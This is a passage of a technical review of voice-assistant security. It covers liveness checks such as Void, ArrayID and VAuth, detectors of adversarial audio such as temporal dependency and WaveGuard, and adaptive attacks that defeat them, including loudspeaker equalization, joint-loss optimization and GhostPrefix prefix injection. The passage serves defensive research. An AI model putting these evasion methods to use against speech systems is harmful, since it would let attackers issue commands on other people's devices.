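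In the team's own data, two phone models recorded all the genuine speech, but 12 devices recorded the replays. A classifier could therefore partly learn to recognize the recording device instead of the loudspeaker.

In another experiment, the researchers trained Void on 20 men and one loudspeaker model. It detected every attack when tested with 20 new men and the same loudspeaker, but only 82.1% with 20 women and two new loudspeakers. The EER in the second test was still only 4.8%. The EER uses the best threshold for the test data, which a manufacturer cannot know in advance, so it can be much lower than the error rate users would experience.

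The Void paper also reports 95.8% precision and 85.2% recall on the team's own recordings, but doesn't specify whether these figures describe attacks or genuine commands. They almost certainly describe genuine commands, because so few of the recordings were genuine. If so, Void wrongly rejected about 15% of genuine commands at that threshold.

*Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* reports a similar gap in a test of Void by the developers of ArrayID. Their rebuilt version was 98.81% accurate on their own indoor recordings but 84.37% accurate on a public collection made indoors, outdoors and in vehicles.

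### Void against other attacks

Ahmed and colleagues then trained Void on all their genuine and replayed recordings and tried it on other attacks:

| Attack | Recordings | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Replay in an unfamiliar building | 119,996 | 96.2% |
| Inaudible command | 311 | 100% |
| Command disguised as noise | 1,250 | 99.7% |
| Replay while two people chatted nearby | 3,600 | 98.2% |
| Synthetic voice | 15,446 | 90.2% |
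| Equalized replay, first method | 350 | 89.1% |
| Equalized replay, second method | 430 | 86.3% |

The result for inaudible commands is encouraging because Void had not been trained on any. But all 311 used the same 21 kHz carrier and the same ultrasonic speaker. With a sample of that size, the true miss rate could also still be about 1%. The team saved these recordings as M4A files, which are usually compressed, but trained Void on uncompressed ones. Compression may have made the attacks easier to recognize.

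The commands disguised as noise are audible and sound like static. They are related to adversarial audio, but this result does not show that Void would detect a command hidden in a song.

Void detected synthetic voices at a lower rate, which is surprising because the researchers played them through four speaker models that were already in Void's training data. A detector that recognized only the loudspeaker should have done about as well as before, so the lower rate suggests that Void also depends on the voice being played. All the synthetic speech came from 2017-era software trained on a single public collection of recordings, so newer voices could give a different result.

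### Equalizing the loudspeaker

An adaptive attacker can edit a recording so that the loudspeaker's output has the frequency balance of a live voice. Ahmed and colleagues tried this by hand with audio-editing software. One method removed background noise and strengthened frequencies below 500 Hz. The other strengthened the lowest frequencies and weakened those above 1 kHz. Void still detected 89.1% of the attacks using the first method and 86.3% of those using the second, but the paper does not give Void's detection rate for the same recordings before editing, so it is unclear how much the editing helped the attacker.

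Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *When the Differences in Frequency Domain are Compensated*, made the adjustment more precise. If S(f) is the strength of the recorded voice at frequency f, and H(f) is how strongly the loudspeaker reproduces that frequency, the loudspeaker produces

H(f)·S(f)

The attacker measures H(f) by playing single tones and recording the results, then divides the recording by it. The loudspeaker now produces

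H(f)·(S(f)/H(f)) = S(f)

which is the original voice. An attacker who cannot reach the loudspeaker, such as one built into the victim's television, can measure another of the same model.

The team tested this attack with six playback devices against eight detectors that use frequency patterns. Most detectors' accuracy fell from above 90% to around 10%, and the best detector's fell from above 97% to around 50%. Void relies on similar evidence, so the attack would probably weaken it too. But the correction has a physical limit, because a small speaker cannot produce much deep sound no matter how strongly the attacker boosts it.

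The correction also leaves a trace, because sharp changes to a spectrum cause ringing, which adds many small peaks to the waveform. Wang and colleagues built a detector, DualGuard, that checks both the ringing and the spectrum. It was about 98% accurate against the equalized attacks and over 90% against ordinary replays. They argue mathematically that any replay must leave one trace or the other. As with LipRead, though, an attacker may only need to make both traces weak enough to pass.

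### Checking the sound around the device (ArrayID)

ArrayID (2022) uses the ring of microphones on a smart speaker. A mouth and a loudspeaker spread sound in different directional patterns, and equalizing a recording for one microphone does not remove this difference.

For each short period and frequency range, the software calculates the standard deviation of the sound's strength across the microphones. It averages these values over the whole command to produce an "array fingerprint." A small neural network uses the fingerprint and other features of the spectrum to classify the command.

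The circular layout should make the fingerprint less dependent on where the user stands. For a source at distance L from the center of a ring of radius r, the distance to microphone k is roughly

dₖ ≈ L − r·cos(θₖ)

where θₖ is the angle between the microphone and the source. Moving the source changes L for every microphone equally, and evenly spaced angles give nearly the same spread from any direction. In simulations with six microphones, the standard deviation of the distances varied by less than 0.001 cm. With two microphones, it varied from 0 to 7.07 cm.

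This explains the fingerprint's stability better than it explains how ArrayID recognizes a loudspeaker. The model treats every source as a single point, although the developers point out elsewhere that mouths and loudspeakers are not points. It also attributes the differences to absorption by the air, which is tiny over a few centimeters. The evidence that ArrayID works therefore comes mainly from its tests.

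Those tests used 20 people and 14 playback devices. ArrayID wrongly rejected 40 of 10,241 genuine commands (0.39%) and accepted 13 of 22,539 replays. Half of the recordings served as training data, so the system was tested on people whose voices it had been trained on. When the team left each person out of training in turn, accuracy fell from 99.84% to 92.97% on average, and to 74.53% for one person. New users would probably have to record some commands first. With about 50 commands per person, or less than three minutes of speech, accuracy was 99.14%.

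Background noise also reduced accuracy, from 98.8% at 45 dB to 86.3% at 65 dB, which is about as loud as conversation.

In a test with 5,775 recordings, ArrayID detected all the equalization attacks from an Amazon Echo, 97.29% of those from a phone and 92.74% of those from an iPad. But Wang and colleagues had designed that attack for detectors with one microphone. An attacker who knew about ArrayID might use several loudspeakers to imitate the way a mouth spreads sound, but its developers did not test this.

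### Matching a command to vibrations on the body (VAuth)

*Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants* (Feng, Fawaz and Shin, 2017) describes VAuth, a presence check that uses the vibrations speech causes in the speaker's body. The user wears a small accelerometer, which measures movement, against the skin in a pair of glasses, an earbud or a necklace. When the assistant receives a command, VAuth compares the assistant's microphone signal with the vibrations.

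The software first removes slow movements such as breathing and walking, then lines up the two signals in time. It discards any sound that arrived while the body was not vibrating. It divides the rest into segments and drops those that are too short to be speech, have a pitch outside 80 to 333 Hz, or do not match the vibrations. Finally, it calculates the correlation

h(t) = (f ⋆ g)(t) / √(E_f·E_g)

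where f is the vibration signal, g is the microphone signal, and E_f and E_g are their energies. The star means that the program slides one signal past the other and measures how well they agree at each shift t. Dividing by the energies prevents a louder sound from getting a higher score. A classifier trained once, on 44 English speech sounds from one of the researchers, decides whether the signals match.

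Feng and colleagues also calculated how likely an accidental match is. If a command contains n speech sounds, the chance that a wrong command passes is at most

e^(−2n(θ − μ)²)

where θ is the score needed to pass and μ is the average score of sounds that do not match. If θ is 0.3 above μ, the limit is about 17% for 10 sounds but only 0.07% for 40. Short commands are therefore the riskiest. The formula assumes that the sounds match or fail independently, so it does not cover an attacker who chooses sounds to resemble what the owner is saying.

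Eighteen people each spoke 30 commands with the sensor in each of the three positions, first standing still and then jogging. While they stood still, VAuth accepted more than 97% of the commands on average. It wrongly matched 0.09% of the pairs that combined the vibrations from one command with the sound of another. Jogging did not reduce its accuracy, and it made no false matches in separate tests with a silent wearer.

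VAuth failed mainly for two people who wore the necklace and spoke quietly. It also worked poorly for a Korean speaker wearing the glasses. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a lack of nasal consonants in Korean. Korean does have nasal consonants, though speakers often weaken them at the start of a phrase. Because the test included only one Korean speaker, the cause could equally have been that person's voice or the fit of the glasses.

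To defeat VAuth, an attacker must make the sensor vibrate in time with the command. The researchers played white noise at up to 90 dB, and the loudest noise affected the accelerometer only from within 30 cm. This protects well against an ordinary loudspeaker across the room, but an attacker could use a tone at which the sensor resonates, or a much more powerful speaker.

An attack during the owner's speech may be easier. VAuth passes on the microphone signal wherever it matches the vibrations well enough, so a quiet sound that overlaps the owner's words would go through with them. In theory, VRIFLE could use this to change the transcript while keeping the microphone signal and the vibrations highly correlated. Feng and colleagues tested recordings artificially rebuilt from the speaker's own commands, and 99% of 3,240 comparisons failed to match. But these recordings replaced the owner's voice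 instead of adding a small disturbance to it.

This kind of check is more convenient on augmented reality headsets because they already touch the wearer's head. In *Secure Voice Input on Augmented Reality Headsets*, Shang and Wu put a contact microphone near the temple and compared the voice traveling through the skull with the voice in the air. Their system accepted genuine users with 97% accuracy and stopped two basic attacks at least 98% of the time. In the first, someone nearby shouts a command. In the second, a thief wears the headset and speaks along with a recording of the owner, so that the contact microphone also picks up a voice. Smart glasses have the same advantage, and *AuthGlass* (2025) provides a benchmark for liveness detection on them.

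### Using Wi-Fi to detect movement (Virtual Security Button)

Lei, Tu and colleagues (2017) propose a presence check that doesn't require the user to wear a device in *The Insecurity of Home Digital Voice Assistants*. They showed that an Echo Dot accepted commands from a Bluetooth speaker up to 8 m away in an empty room. An attacker who controlled the speaker could open a garage door, or order a laptop on the owner's account and collect it from the doorstep. The researchers reasoned that the attacker would wait until everyone was out, because people at home would hear the commands.

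The Virtual Security Button keeps the assistant's microphone off until someone moves nearby. The device exchanges 50 short messages a second with the home's Wi-Fi router and measures how the signal changes. A moving person changes the reflections that reach the device. Movement outside has less effect because a signal that reflects off someone there has to pass through the wall twice.

The software calculates how far each measurement is from the recent average, using the same Mahalanobis distance as MicGuard. After ten unusual measurements in a row, or a fifth of a second of movement, it turns the microphone on for a period such as one minute.

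Six volunteers waved a hand, sat down and stood up, or jumped, both inside and outside three spaces. The system works only if the weakest movement inside gives a higher reading than the strongest one outside:

| Test room | Weakest movement inside | Strongest movement outside |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden walls, router at the edge | 0.191 | 0.373 |
| Wooden walls, router moved inward | 0.312 | 0.241 |
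| Brick walls | 0.147 | 0.042 |

In the first arrangement, someone jumping outside near the router had a stronger effect than someone waving inside, so Lei and colleagues advise against placing the router near an outside wall. They set the threshold at half the difference between the two readings, but presumably mean halfway between them. In the second arrangement, half the difference would be only 0.036, so every tested movement outside would turn on the microphone.

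In a 100-minute test in a two-bedroom apartment, movement outside never activated the device. The paper does not give a false alarm rate or a miss rate, and the test was too short to rule out a true rate of almost two false activations an hour.

A bigger problem is that the Virtual Security Button does not link the movement to the command. A person cooking dinner would keep the microphone on almost continuously. That may be acceptable for audible attacks, which the cook would notice, but inaudible commands work just as well with someone in the room. Lei and colleagues excluded inaudible attacks because they required special equipment within 2 m of the device. Later attacks overcame each limit.

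The researchers also argue that a pet's movement is harmless because no voice command follows it. But an attacker could repeat a command every 30 seconds until one coincided with movement.

### Detecting sound from behind a window or door

Some attackers may stay outside and play an ordinary recording through a window. In *Defending against Thru-barrier Stealthy Voice Attacks via Cross-Domain Sensing on Phoneme Sounds* (2022), Shi, Zhao and colleagues placed a loudspeaker 10 cm from a glass window or wooden door, with the target device 2 m beyond it. At 75 dB, replayed wake words activated an Amazon Echo, a Google Home and a MacBook Pro in all ten attempts. An iPhone woke six times through the window and seven through the door.

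Glass and wood weaken frequencies above about 500 Hz more than lower ones, so a command from outside should sound muffled. But some speech sounds naturally contain little high-frequency energy. When the researchers played the vowel in "cat" through a window, its spectrum was similar to that of a "v" spoken in the room.

Their defense uses a smartwatch to make the difference clearer. The watch and the assistant both record the command. The watch then plays both recordings through its own speaker and measures the vibrations with its accelerometer. The accelerometer responds weakly to low-frequency sound and adds random noise to it, but picks up higher frequencies better. It samples only about 200 times a second, so aliasing shifts high frequencies to lower ones. For example, a 1,050 Hz tone appears at 50 Hz.

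A command spoken in the room produces similar vibrations from both recordings. A command that comes through a barrier consists mostly of low frequencies, so its vibrations contain more random noise and match less well. The software uses only the speech sounds that show this difference most clearly. In experiments in four rooms over five months, the EER was below 4% for attackers using their own voices, replayed recordings, synthetic voices or commands disguised as noise.

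Unlike Void, this check can catch a live person speaking outside. But it does not address a command from a hijacked television in the same room, because that sound never passes through a barrier. An attacker outside could also boost the high frequencies to make up for the loss, though this would make the sound louder and easier to notice. Playing the recordings aloud on the watch would add a delay and some noise after each command.

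### What attackers and users have to do

The five checks differ greatly in the effort they require from an attacker, and the stronger ones generally ask more of the user:

| Check | What the attacker must do | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|
| Void | Equalize the loudspeaker | Nothing extra |
| ArrayID | Imitate how a mouth spreads sound | Record about 50 commands for best results |
| Virtual Security Button | Attack soon after something moves | Move before speaking |
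| Barrier detection | Attack from inside the room, or restore the lost frequencies | Wear a smartwatch |
| VAuth | Make the sensor on the body vibrate with the command | Wear the sensor against the skin |

VAuth looks the hardest to defeat from a distance, because an attacker with a prepared recording still cannot easily shake the owner's glasses. It is also the least convenient. Anyone who took the sensor off would lose access to the assistant or need a way around the check, which an attacker might also use. In a survey of 952 people, 70% said they would wear at least one version, but Feng and colleagues had just told them about the attacks. The prototype's battery lasted about a week, and a successful match took 364 milliseconds on average.

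False alarms would be a problem for Void in particular, though Ahmed and colleagues point out that about 90% of phone assistant users give fewer than 20 commands a month. For these users, a 5% false alarm rate would cause at most about one wrong refusal a month. Ahmed and colleagues suggest asking for a spoken password after a rejection, but an attacker could record that too. Feng and colleagues suggest skipping the check for harmless requests such as the weather, which would reduce the inconvenience while still protecting commands such as unlocking a door.

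A liveness check also blocks legitimate uses of loudspeakers. Ahmed and colleagues see this as an advantage because an assistant could ignore the television. But some people who cannot speak use a device that speaks for them, and Void and ArrayID would treat their commands as attacks. VAuth would also reject these commands because the user's body does not vibrate with the speech. An assistant could make an exception for a registered device, but it would need a secure way to recognize the device, since an attacker could play the same synthetic voice.

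People with atypical voices could face similar problems. VAuth discards sounds without regular vocal cord vibrations, so it would reject whispering and probably the speech of some people with damaged vocal cords. Its upper pitch limit of 333 Hz could exclude some young children. The Void team's participants were mostly between 20 and 49, and the Void, ArrayID and VAuth papers report no tests on people with speech disorders. The average error rates in these papers are therefore poor evidence of how often the checks would reject the people who may depend on voice control the most. The Virtual Security Button accepts any voice, but someone who uses an assistant because of limited movement may be unable to wave a hand to turn it on.

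## Comparing the transcripts of part and whole (temporal dependency)

A defense can also detect adversarial audio from the recognizer's transcripts, whatever the sound's source. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed transcribing the first part of a recording on its own and checking whether the result matches the start of the full transcript. "Temporal dependency" means that each moment of speech is related to the moments around it. Recognizers use this context to choose between similar-sounding words.

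Cutting a genuine recording removes some context, but the remaining part still contains real words. In adversarial audio, the target words exist only in the recognizer's output. The attacker adjusts the whole recording until the recognizer transcribes it as the target sentence, so the first half of the recording, transcribed alone, need not produce the first half of that sentence.

The method needs no new hardware or retraining. Like other comparisons of transcripts, it should do little against inaudible commands.

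### How the comparison works

The detector follows four steps:

1. Choose a fraction k, such as ½.
2. Transcribe the first k of the recording.
3. Transcribe the whole recording and keep as many characters from the start as the first transcript contains.
4. Measure the distance between the two texts, and flag the recording if it exceeds a threshold.

In this invented example, k is ½. The genuine command is "turn off the kitchen lights", and the attack is a song that the recognizer transcribes as "open the front door":

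| | First half alone | Start of full transcript | Edits | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine command | turn off the kid | turn off the kit | 1 of 16 | 6% |
| Attack | oh the fun | open the f | 5 of 10 | 50% |

With a threshold of 30%, the defense would accept the genuine command and flag the song. The command has one error because the cut fell in the middle of "kitchen". Yang and colleagues saw the same effect in a real recording, where "rats" became "raps". In one of their attacks, the full transcript was "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but the transcript of the first half alone was "he goes cancer".

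### Results against naive attackers

Yang and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech with the optimization method of Carlini and Wagner. They used clips of about four seconds from LibriSpeech and from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' recordings. They compared three distance measures: CER, word error rate (WER, the same calculation with words instead of characters) and the length of the matching text before the first difference. With k at ½, the AUC values were:

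| Distance measure | LibriSpeech | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 93.0% | 93.6% |
| CER | 93.3% | 91.6% |
| Matching start | 80.6% | 85.9% |

A small neural network trained to separate attacks from genuine recordings reached only 64.5% and 71.2%. A longer first part helped somewhat, and with k at ⅘, the AUC for CER on LibriSpeech rose to 96.9%.

The detector also caught every sample from CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in songs and targets Kaldi, an open-source recognizer. But the team reported no test on unaltered songs, so it is unclear how often music would cause a false alarm. They left out a dataset of one-second, single-word recordings, which are too short for a useful comparison. Short voice assistant commands such as "stop" would pose the same problem.

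An AUC of 93% is modest for a device that handles many genuine commands, and Yang and colleagues gave no error rates at a fixed threshold. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer later retested the method in *DistriBlock* (2023) on seven newer recognizers in English, German, Italian and Mandarin. The average AUC was 95.3% on clean speech and 93.3% on noisy speech. The AUC was lowest, at 85.6%, for the Italian recognizer, which also made the most errors on ordinary speech.

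They also chose thresholds to keep the false alarm rate at or below 1%, but it averaged 3%. Average accuracy was 86.7%. With equal numbers of attacks and genuine recordings, these figures imply that the detector missed about 24% of attacks.

The method is much less effective against attacks that only garble the transcript. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) describes one that removes faint parts of the sound that people hardly notice but recognizers rely on. The detector's AUC against it was 52.7%, close to chance. The attack doesn't optimize the whole recording to produce a particular sentence, so cutting the recording disrupts less. It can stop an assistant from understanding its owner, but it can't make the assistant carry out a chosen command.

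### The original adaptive attacks

Yang and colleagues also tested three attacks that assume the attacker knows the method. In the first, they altered only the first half of a recording and tried to make it carry the whole target sentence. This succeeded in 2% of attempts. In the second, they optimized the two halves separately and joined them. The halves worked alone, giving "this is an" and "adversarial example", but the joined recording was transcribed mostly as the original speech, because each half changed the other's context.

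The third attack optimized the whole and the part together. It looked for the smallest change δ to a recording x that minimized

‖δ‖² + c·(ℓ(x + δ, t) + ℓ((x + δ)ₖ, tₖ))

Here t is the target sentence, and the subscript k marks the first part of the recording or the sentence. The loss ℓ measures how far the recognizer is from producing the desired text, and c sets the balance between making the attack succeed and keeping the change to the recording small.

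This attack worked well if the attacker knew k. With both sides using ½, the AUC fell to 60.7% for WER and 51.8% for CER. The researchers therefore suggested that the defender pick k at random between 0.2 and 0.8 for each recording. These are the AUC values for WER:

| Fractions the attacker optimized for | Detector uses ½ | Detector picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 60.7% | 88.9% |
| ½, ⅔, ¾ | 66.5% | 78.5% |
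| ½, ⅔, ¾, ⅘, ⅚ | 73.6% | 73.4% |
| Random | 88.0% | 87.3% |

Yang and colleagues concluded that the random version was robust in all cases. There is reason to doubt this, since the AUC in the last column fell steadily as the attacker covered more fractions. Their main summary of the adaptive tests listed only the bottom right result, which was nearly the attacker's worst.

### The 2020 reexamination

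In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reexamined thirteen published defenses and defeated all of them. Temporal dependency was the only audio defense among the thirteen. Carlini had helped create the attack that Yang and colleagues used in their main tests.

The team thought that the third adaptive attack was almost exactly right, but one result made them suspect an error. Yang and colleagues had set no limit on how much the attack could change the recording, but the attack did not always succeed. Without a limit, an attack should eventually succeed every time, even if it has to drown out the original sound with noise.

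Tramèr's team at first suspected that the attack needed separate weights for the whole and the part, but it also worked when they rebuilt it with a single weight. The fault therefore probably lay in the details of the original implementation. The team could not confirm this because Yang and colleagues had not released their attack code.

The rebuilt attack minimized

ℓ(x′, t) + ℓ(x′ₖ, t₁…ₗ)

where x′ is the altered recording and l is the number of characters that the recognizer currently produces for its first part. The attack steered this part toward the first l characters of the target sentence. Steering it toward the current full transcript instead would have made the two goals conflict, because that transcript is still wrong for much of the search. The program optimized for k = ¼, ½ and ¾ at the same time, and tightened the limit on the change only after the two transcripts matched exactly.

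Tramèr and colleagues produced the target sentence and passed the detector with random k every time. Evading the detector required only slightly larger changes to the audio. On a scale of 65,536 possible values, the largest change to any sample in a recording had a median of 41 without the detector and 46 with it, an increase of about 1 dB.

The attack passes the detector because the attacker can use the recognizer's own gradients to make the whole recording produce the target and the part produce the start of the target. The ordinary loss covers both. Yang and colleagues had argued that adaptive attacks are difficult because a program cannot calculate gradients through cutting and comparing transcripts, but the attacker doesn't need those gradients.

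The attacker also has plenty of room to meet the extra requirement, because a four-second clip at 16,000 samples a second contains 64,000 numbers to adjust, while the target transcript may have only a few dozen characters. Choosing k at random adds little protection because neighboring fractions share most of their sound. The researchers hoped an attack built for three fractions would also work for those in between, and their tests confirmed it.

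Zhang, Yan and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method in *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency*. They limited the change at each moment to a fixed proportion of the original sound, so that the altered waveform kept its shape. With k at ½, the AUC for CER was 50.7%, compared with 93.3% in the original tests. However, they took the 93.3% from the original paper and attacked a different recognizer, Wav2letter+, so some of the drop may come from the recognizer. Liu and Ditzler (2020), in *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency*, also greatly reduced detection by controlling temporal dependency directly. *WaveGuard* (2021), which compares transcripts before and after altering the audio, treats temporal dependency as an ineffective defense.

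### How to build an adaptive test

Nearly all of the thirteen defenses had already passed adaptive tests by their own developers. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the developers had the right tools but used them badly.

The attack should be as simple as possible, ideally plain gradient descent on one loss that covers both the recognizer and the detector, because each added term can introduce an error. A lower loss should always mean that the attacker is closer to success. If the loss can fall while the attack gets no closer to passing the detector, even a perfect search may fail, and the defense will look stronger than it is.

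A tester should then check that the attack works. Running it for longer should not keep improving the result, an adaptive attack should do much better than a naive one, and an attack that can change the recording without limit should succeed 100% of the time. When it does, the tester should measure how much the attacker had to change the recording.

Finally, the tester has to design the attack for the defense being tested. Reusing an attack that defeated an earlier defense is only a basic check, because someone can always build a weak defense that happens to stop it. VRIFLE's test of LipRead came closer to this standard than LipRead's own evaluation did.

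### Attacks played through the air

The comparison needs only a recording and a recognizer, so in principle it also works on sound from a loudspeaker. In the *DistriBlock* tests, noisy speech with both background noise and echoes lowered the average AUC by only two percentage points, so these distortions are not the main obstacle.

A bigger problem is that the detector works much less well against some attacks than others. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) describes two attacks, Occam and NI-Occam. Occam sends audio files to online speech services, and the detector separated these files from genuine commands perfectly, with an AUC of 100%. NI-Occam plays sound to nearby devices and needs no access to them beforehand. It succeeded on 4 to 6 of 10 commands on each of five assistants, including Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa, with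 up to three tries per command. The detector's AUC against NI-Occam was only 68%.

The researchers explain that NI-Occam usually changes only a small piece of the recording, so cutting the recording often leaves the change intact. The test used only 40 attacks and 40 genuine commands. NI-Occam's developers had not tried to evade the detector, so an attacker who did would probably succeed more often. Tramèr's team tested their own attack only on audio files, so their results do not show how much louder the change would have to be when played over the air.

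### Streaming recognizers and later work

Many recognizers now transcribe speech while the person is still talking, so they already produce transcripts of partial recordings, and comparing these with the full transcript would take little extra computation. *Confucius4-R2T2* (2026), a paper on real-time transcription, defines the same measurement for ordinary speech as the length of the text that the transcript so far shares with the final one.

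Streaming recognizers often revise their early guesses as more sound arrives, which *WhisperPipe* (2026) identifies as a core difficulty of streaming recognition. A detector could mistake these revisions for signs of an attack. Waiting longer between partial results reduces revisions, according to *Analyzing the Quality and Stability of a Streaming End-to-End On-Device Speech Recognizer* (2020), but also delays the text. If a recognizer never revised its output, its partial transcript would always match the start of the final one, for attacks as well as genuine speech, so the detector could not use this comparison to tell them apart.

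A recent attack on streaming recognizers might pass the comparison unmodified. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) optimized sounds of about one second that resemble a notification tone or other background noise. An attacker plays one just before someone speaks, and the recognizer either adds the attacker's phrase to the start of the transcript or replaces the transcript entirely. Over the air, these two versions succeeded 91.5% and 89.5% of the time. In one demonstration, the sound added "Give me a wrong answer" to a question about the US capital, and the assistant answered Albuquerque.

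The sound comes first, so both the part and the whole would contain it. It works regardless of what the person says next, so cutting off the end of the speech should make little difference. Liu and colleagues did not test this, and they do not mention the comparison when they discuss possible defenses.

No defense from 2025 or 2026 appears to build directly on temporal dependency. The closest successor is DistriBlock, which examines the probabilities that the recognizer assigns to possible letters or word pieces at each step. Attacks tend to make these probabilities less concentrated on one option. In tests by Pizarro and colleagues, DistriBlock's average AUC was 98.9% on clean speech and 97.0% on noisy speech, a few points higher than temporal dependency's.

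An adaptive attack reduced DistriBlock's accuracy to roughly chance for most versions of the detector, but the noise it added to the audio had to be much louder. For one English recognizer, the noise rose from about 33 dB below the speech to 14 dB below. Pizarro and colleagues then caught most of these attacks by filtering the audio and comparing the transcripts from before and after. But they had not designed the attack to survive the filters, so the test does not show how well the two defenses together would work against an attacker who prepared for both.

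## Comparing transcripts before and after altering the audio (WaveGuard)

A detector can also leave the recording whole and alter it slightly, for example by compressing or filtering it, then compare the transcripts from before and after. Recognizers are trained on speech recorded with many microphones in many rooms, so a small alteration rarely changes how they transcribe a genuine command. The transcript of adversarial audio is less stable, because attackers keep their changes to the audio as quiet as possible, which leaves little margin for further alteration. A slight alteration can bring back the original words or produce nonsense, so a large difference between the transcripts suggests an attack.

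### Compression, filtering and a vote

*Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita, 2018) tested the idea on a small recognizer and ten spoken words. A genetic algorithm produced the attacks by trial and selection, without needing the recognizer's gradients.

The researchers altered each recording in six ways. They compressed it with two music formats (MP3 and AAC) and two internet-call formats (Speex and Opus), filtered out very low and very high frequencies, and shifted the sound to one side while making it 1% longer. Each method counted the recording as an attack if its alteration changed the recognized word.

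Speex was the best single method, with 93.7% precision and 88.5% recall. Filtering had the highest precision, 97.3%, but caught only 40.6% of attacks. Requiring votes from at least two of the six methods gave 93.5% precision and 91.2% recall. Half of the test recordings were attacks, so these figures imply a false alarm rate of about 6%. At that rate, a household that gives 20 commands a day would have more than one wrongly refused each day, on average. WaveGuard predicts that a combination would be harder to evade than a single method, but does not test this against an adaptive attacker.

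### WaveGuard's five transformations

*WaveGuard*, which Shehzeen Hussain, Paarth Neekhara and colleagues at the University of California San Diego published in 2021, applies the idea to whole sentences. The software transcribes a recording, alters the audio with a transformation, and transcribes the result. It rejects the recording if the character error rate (CER) between the two transcripts is above a threshold. The researchers tested five transformations, one at a time.

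Quantization rounds every sample to one of 64 values. A 16-bit recording has 65,536 possible values, so the 64 values are 1,024 apart. If an attacker changes a sample by 100, the original and altered samples round to the same value about nine times out of ten, which removes the change.

Resampling reduces the recording from 16,000 to 6,000 samples a second, then fills in the missing samples by interpolation. This removes nearly everything above 3 kHz, including any part of the attack in that range.

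Filtering weakens the highest and lowest frequencies. The software finds the recording's typical center frequency, then reduces everything above 1.5 times that frequency or below a tenth of it.

Mel-spectrogram inversion reduces audio to a coarse record of how strong the sound is in each of 80 frequency bands over time. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, like the resolution of human hearing. It discards the phase, which describes how the waves line up in time, and builds a new waveform that fits the record. An attack that depends on the exact shape of the original waveform should no longer work.

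Linear predictive coding (LPC) treats a voice as a sound source, the vocal cords, followed by a filter, the vocal tract. It predicts each sample from the 20 before it:

x(n) = a₁·x(n − 1) + a₂·x(n − 2) + … + a₂₀·x(n − 20) + e(n)

The coefficients a₁ to a₂₀ describe the vocal tract during a 25-millisecond window, and e(n) is the prediction error. WaveGuard keeps the coefficients but replaces e(n) with random noise, so the rebuilt speech has the same words but sounds like a whisper. To still work after this, an attack has to change the coefficients, and therefore the speech sounds.

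### An example with two transcripts

These transcripts from the WaveGuard tests compare a genuine recording and an attack before and after mel-spectrogram inversion:

| | Before | After | Edits | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine recording | i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about | i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| Attack | hey google | this is no place for you | 19 of 24 | 79% |

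The second transcript of the attack is what the person in the recording said. WaveGuard divides the number of edits by the length of the longer transcript, so its CER cannot exceed 100%. A threshold of 30% would separate these two recordings easily.

Other attacks change less. Quantization changed the transcript of one from "hey google cancel my medical appointment" to "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment". That is 6 edits in 43 characters, or 14%, so the same threshold would miss it. The researchers chose their thresholds using a separate set of attacks and genuine recordings.

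### Results against naive attackers

The team used 100 clips from Common Voice and four attacks. The first was Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech. Two others targeted Lingvo, a recognizer from Google: a "masked" attack that hides its alterations beneath louder sounds, and a "room" attack that simulates echoes during optimization so that it can survive playback. The fourth adds the same prepared sound to any recording and only garbles the transcript. The table gives the share of all recordings, attacks and genuine, that each version of WaveGuard labeled correctly:

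| Transformation | Carlini and Wagner | Masked | Room | Garbling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 98.5% | 99% | 95% | 88% |
| Resampling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Filtering | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Mel inversion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| LPC | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

These scores are higher than those for temporal dependency, but 100 genuine clips are too few to measure a low false alarm rate. The team also fed every attack to the recognizer as a file, including the one designed for playback.

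Garbling attacks were harder to detect because they distort the original transcript instead of replacing it with a very different sentence. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Wu and Rajan (2021) also found WaveGuard less effective against their own garbling attacks than against two earlier attacks. Their attacks alter only sounds that are masked by louder ones.

### How much louder an adaptive attack must be

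An adaptive attacker needs both transcripts to match the target sentence t. The WaveGuard team therefore searched for a change δ that minimized

ℓ(x + δ, t) + ℓ(g(x + δ), t)

This is nearly the same attack that defeated temporal dependency, with the altered recording in place of the first part. One obstacle is that rounding has no useful gradient. For quantization and filtering, the researchers ran the real transformation to get the transcript but calculated the gradient as if the transformation had changed nothing. For the other three, they wrote versions whose gradients a program can calculate.

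In the next table, the size of the change is the largest change to any sample, averaged over the recordings, on a scale from −32,768 to 32,767. The loudness compares the peak of the added sound with the peak of the speech:

| Transformation | Size of change | Loudness | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 81 | −45 dB | |
| Filtering | 92 | −44 dB | 45% |
| Quantization | 215 | −37 dB | 11% |
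| Resampling | 342 | −33 dB | 31% |
| LPC | 2,167 | −17 dB | 21% |
| Mel inversion | 2,461 | −15 dB | 48% |

All five detectors fell to chance or below. An AUC below 50% means that attacks looked less suspicious than genuine speech. This happened because the attacker had made the two transcripts of the attack audio agree, while those of genuine speech often differ slightly.

To evade filtering, an attacker had to make the added sound only about 1 dB louder, compared with 9 dB for quantization and 13 dB for resampling. All three attacks remained quieter than the background noise of a quiet room, which the researchers put at about 31 dB below a person talking. LPC and mel inversion required increases of about 29 and 30 dB, which made the added sound clearly audible. When the team capped the size of the change at 500, the AUC was still 94% for LPC and 97% for mel inversion.

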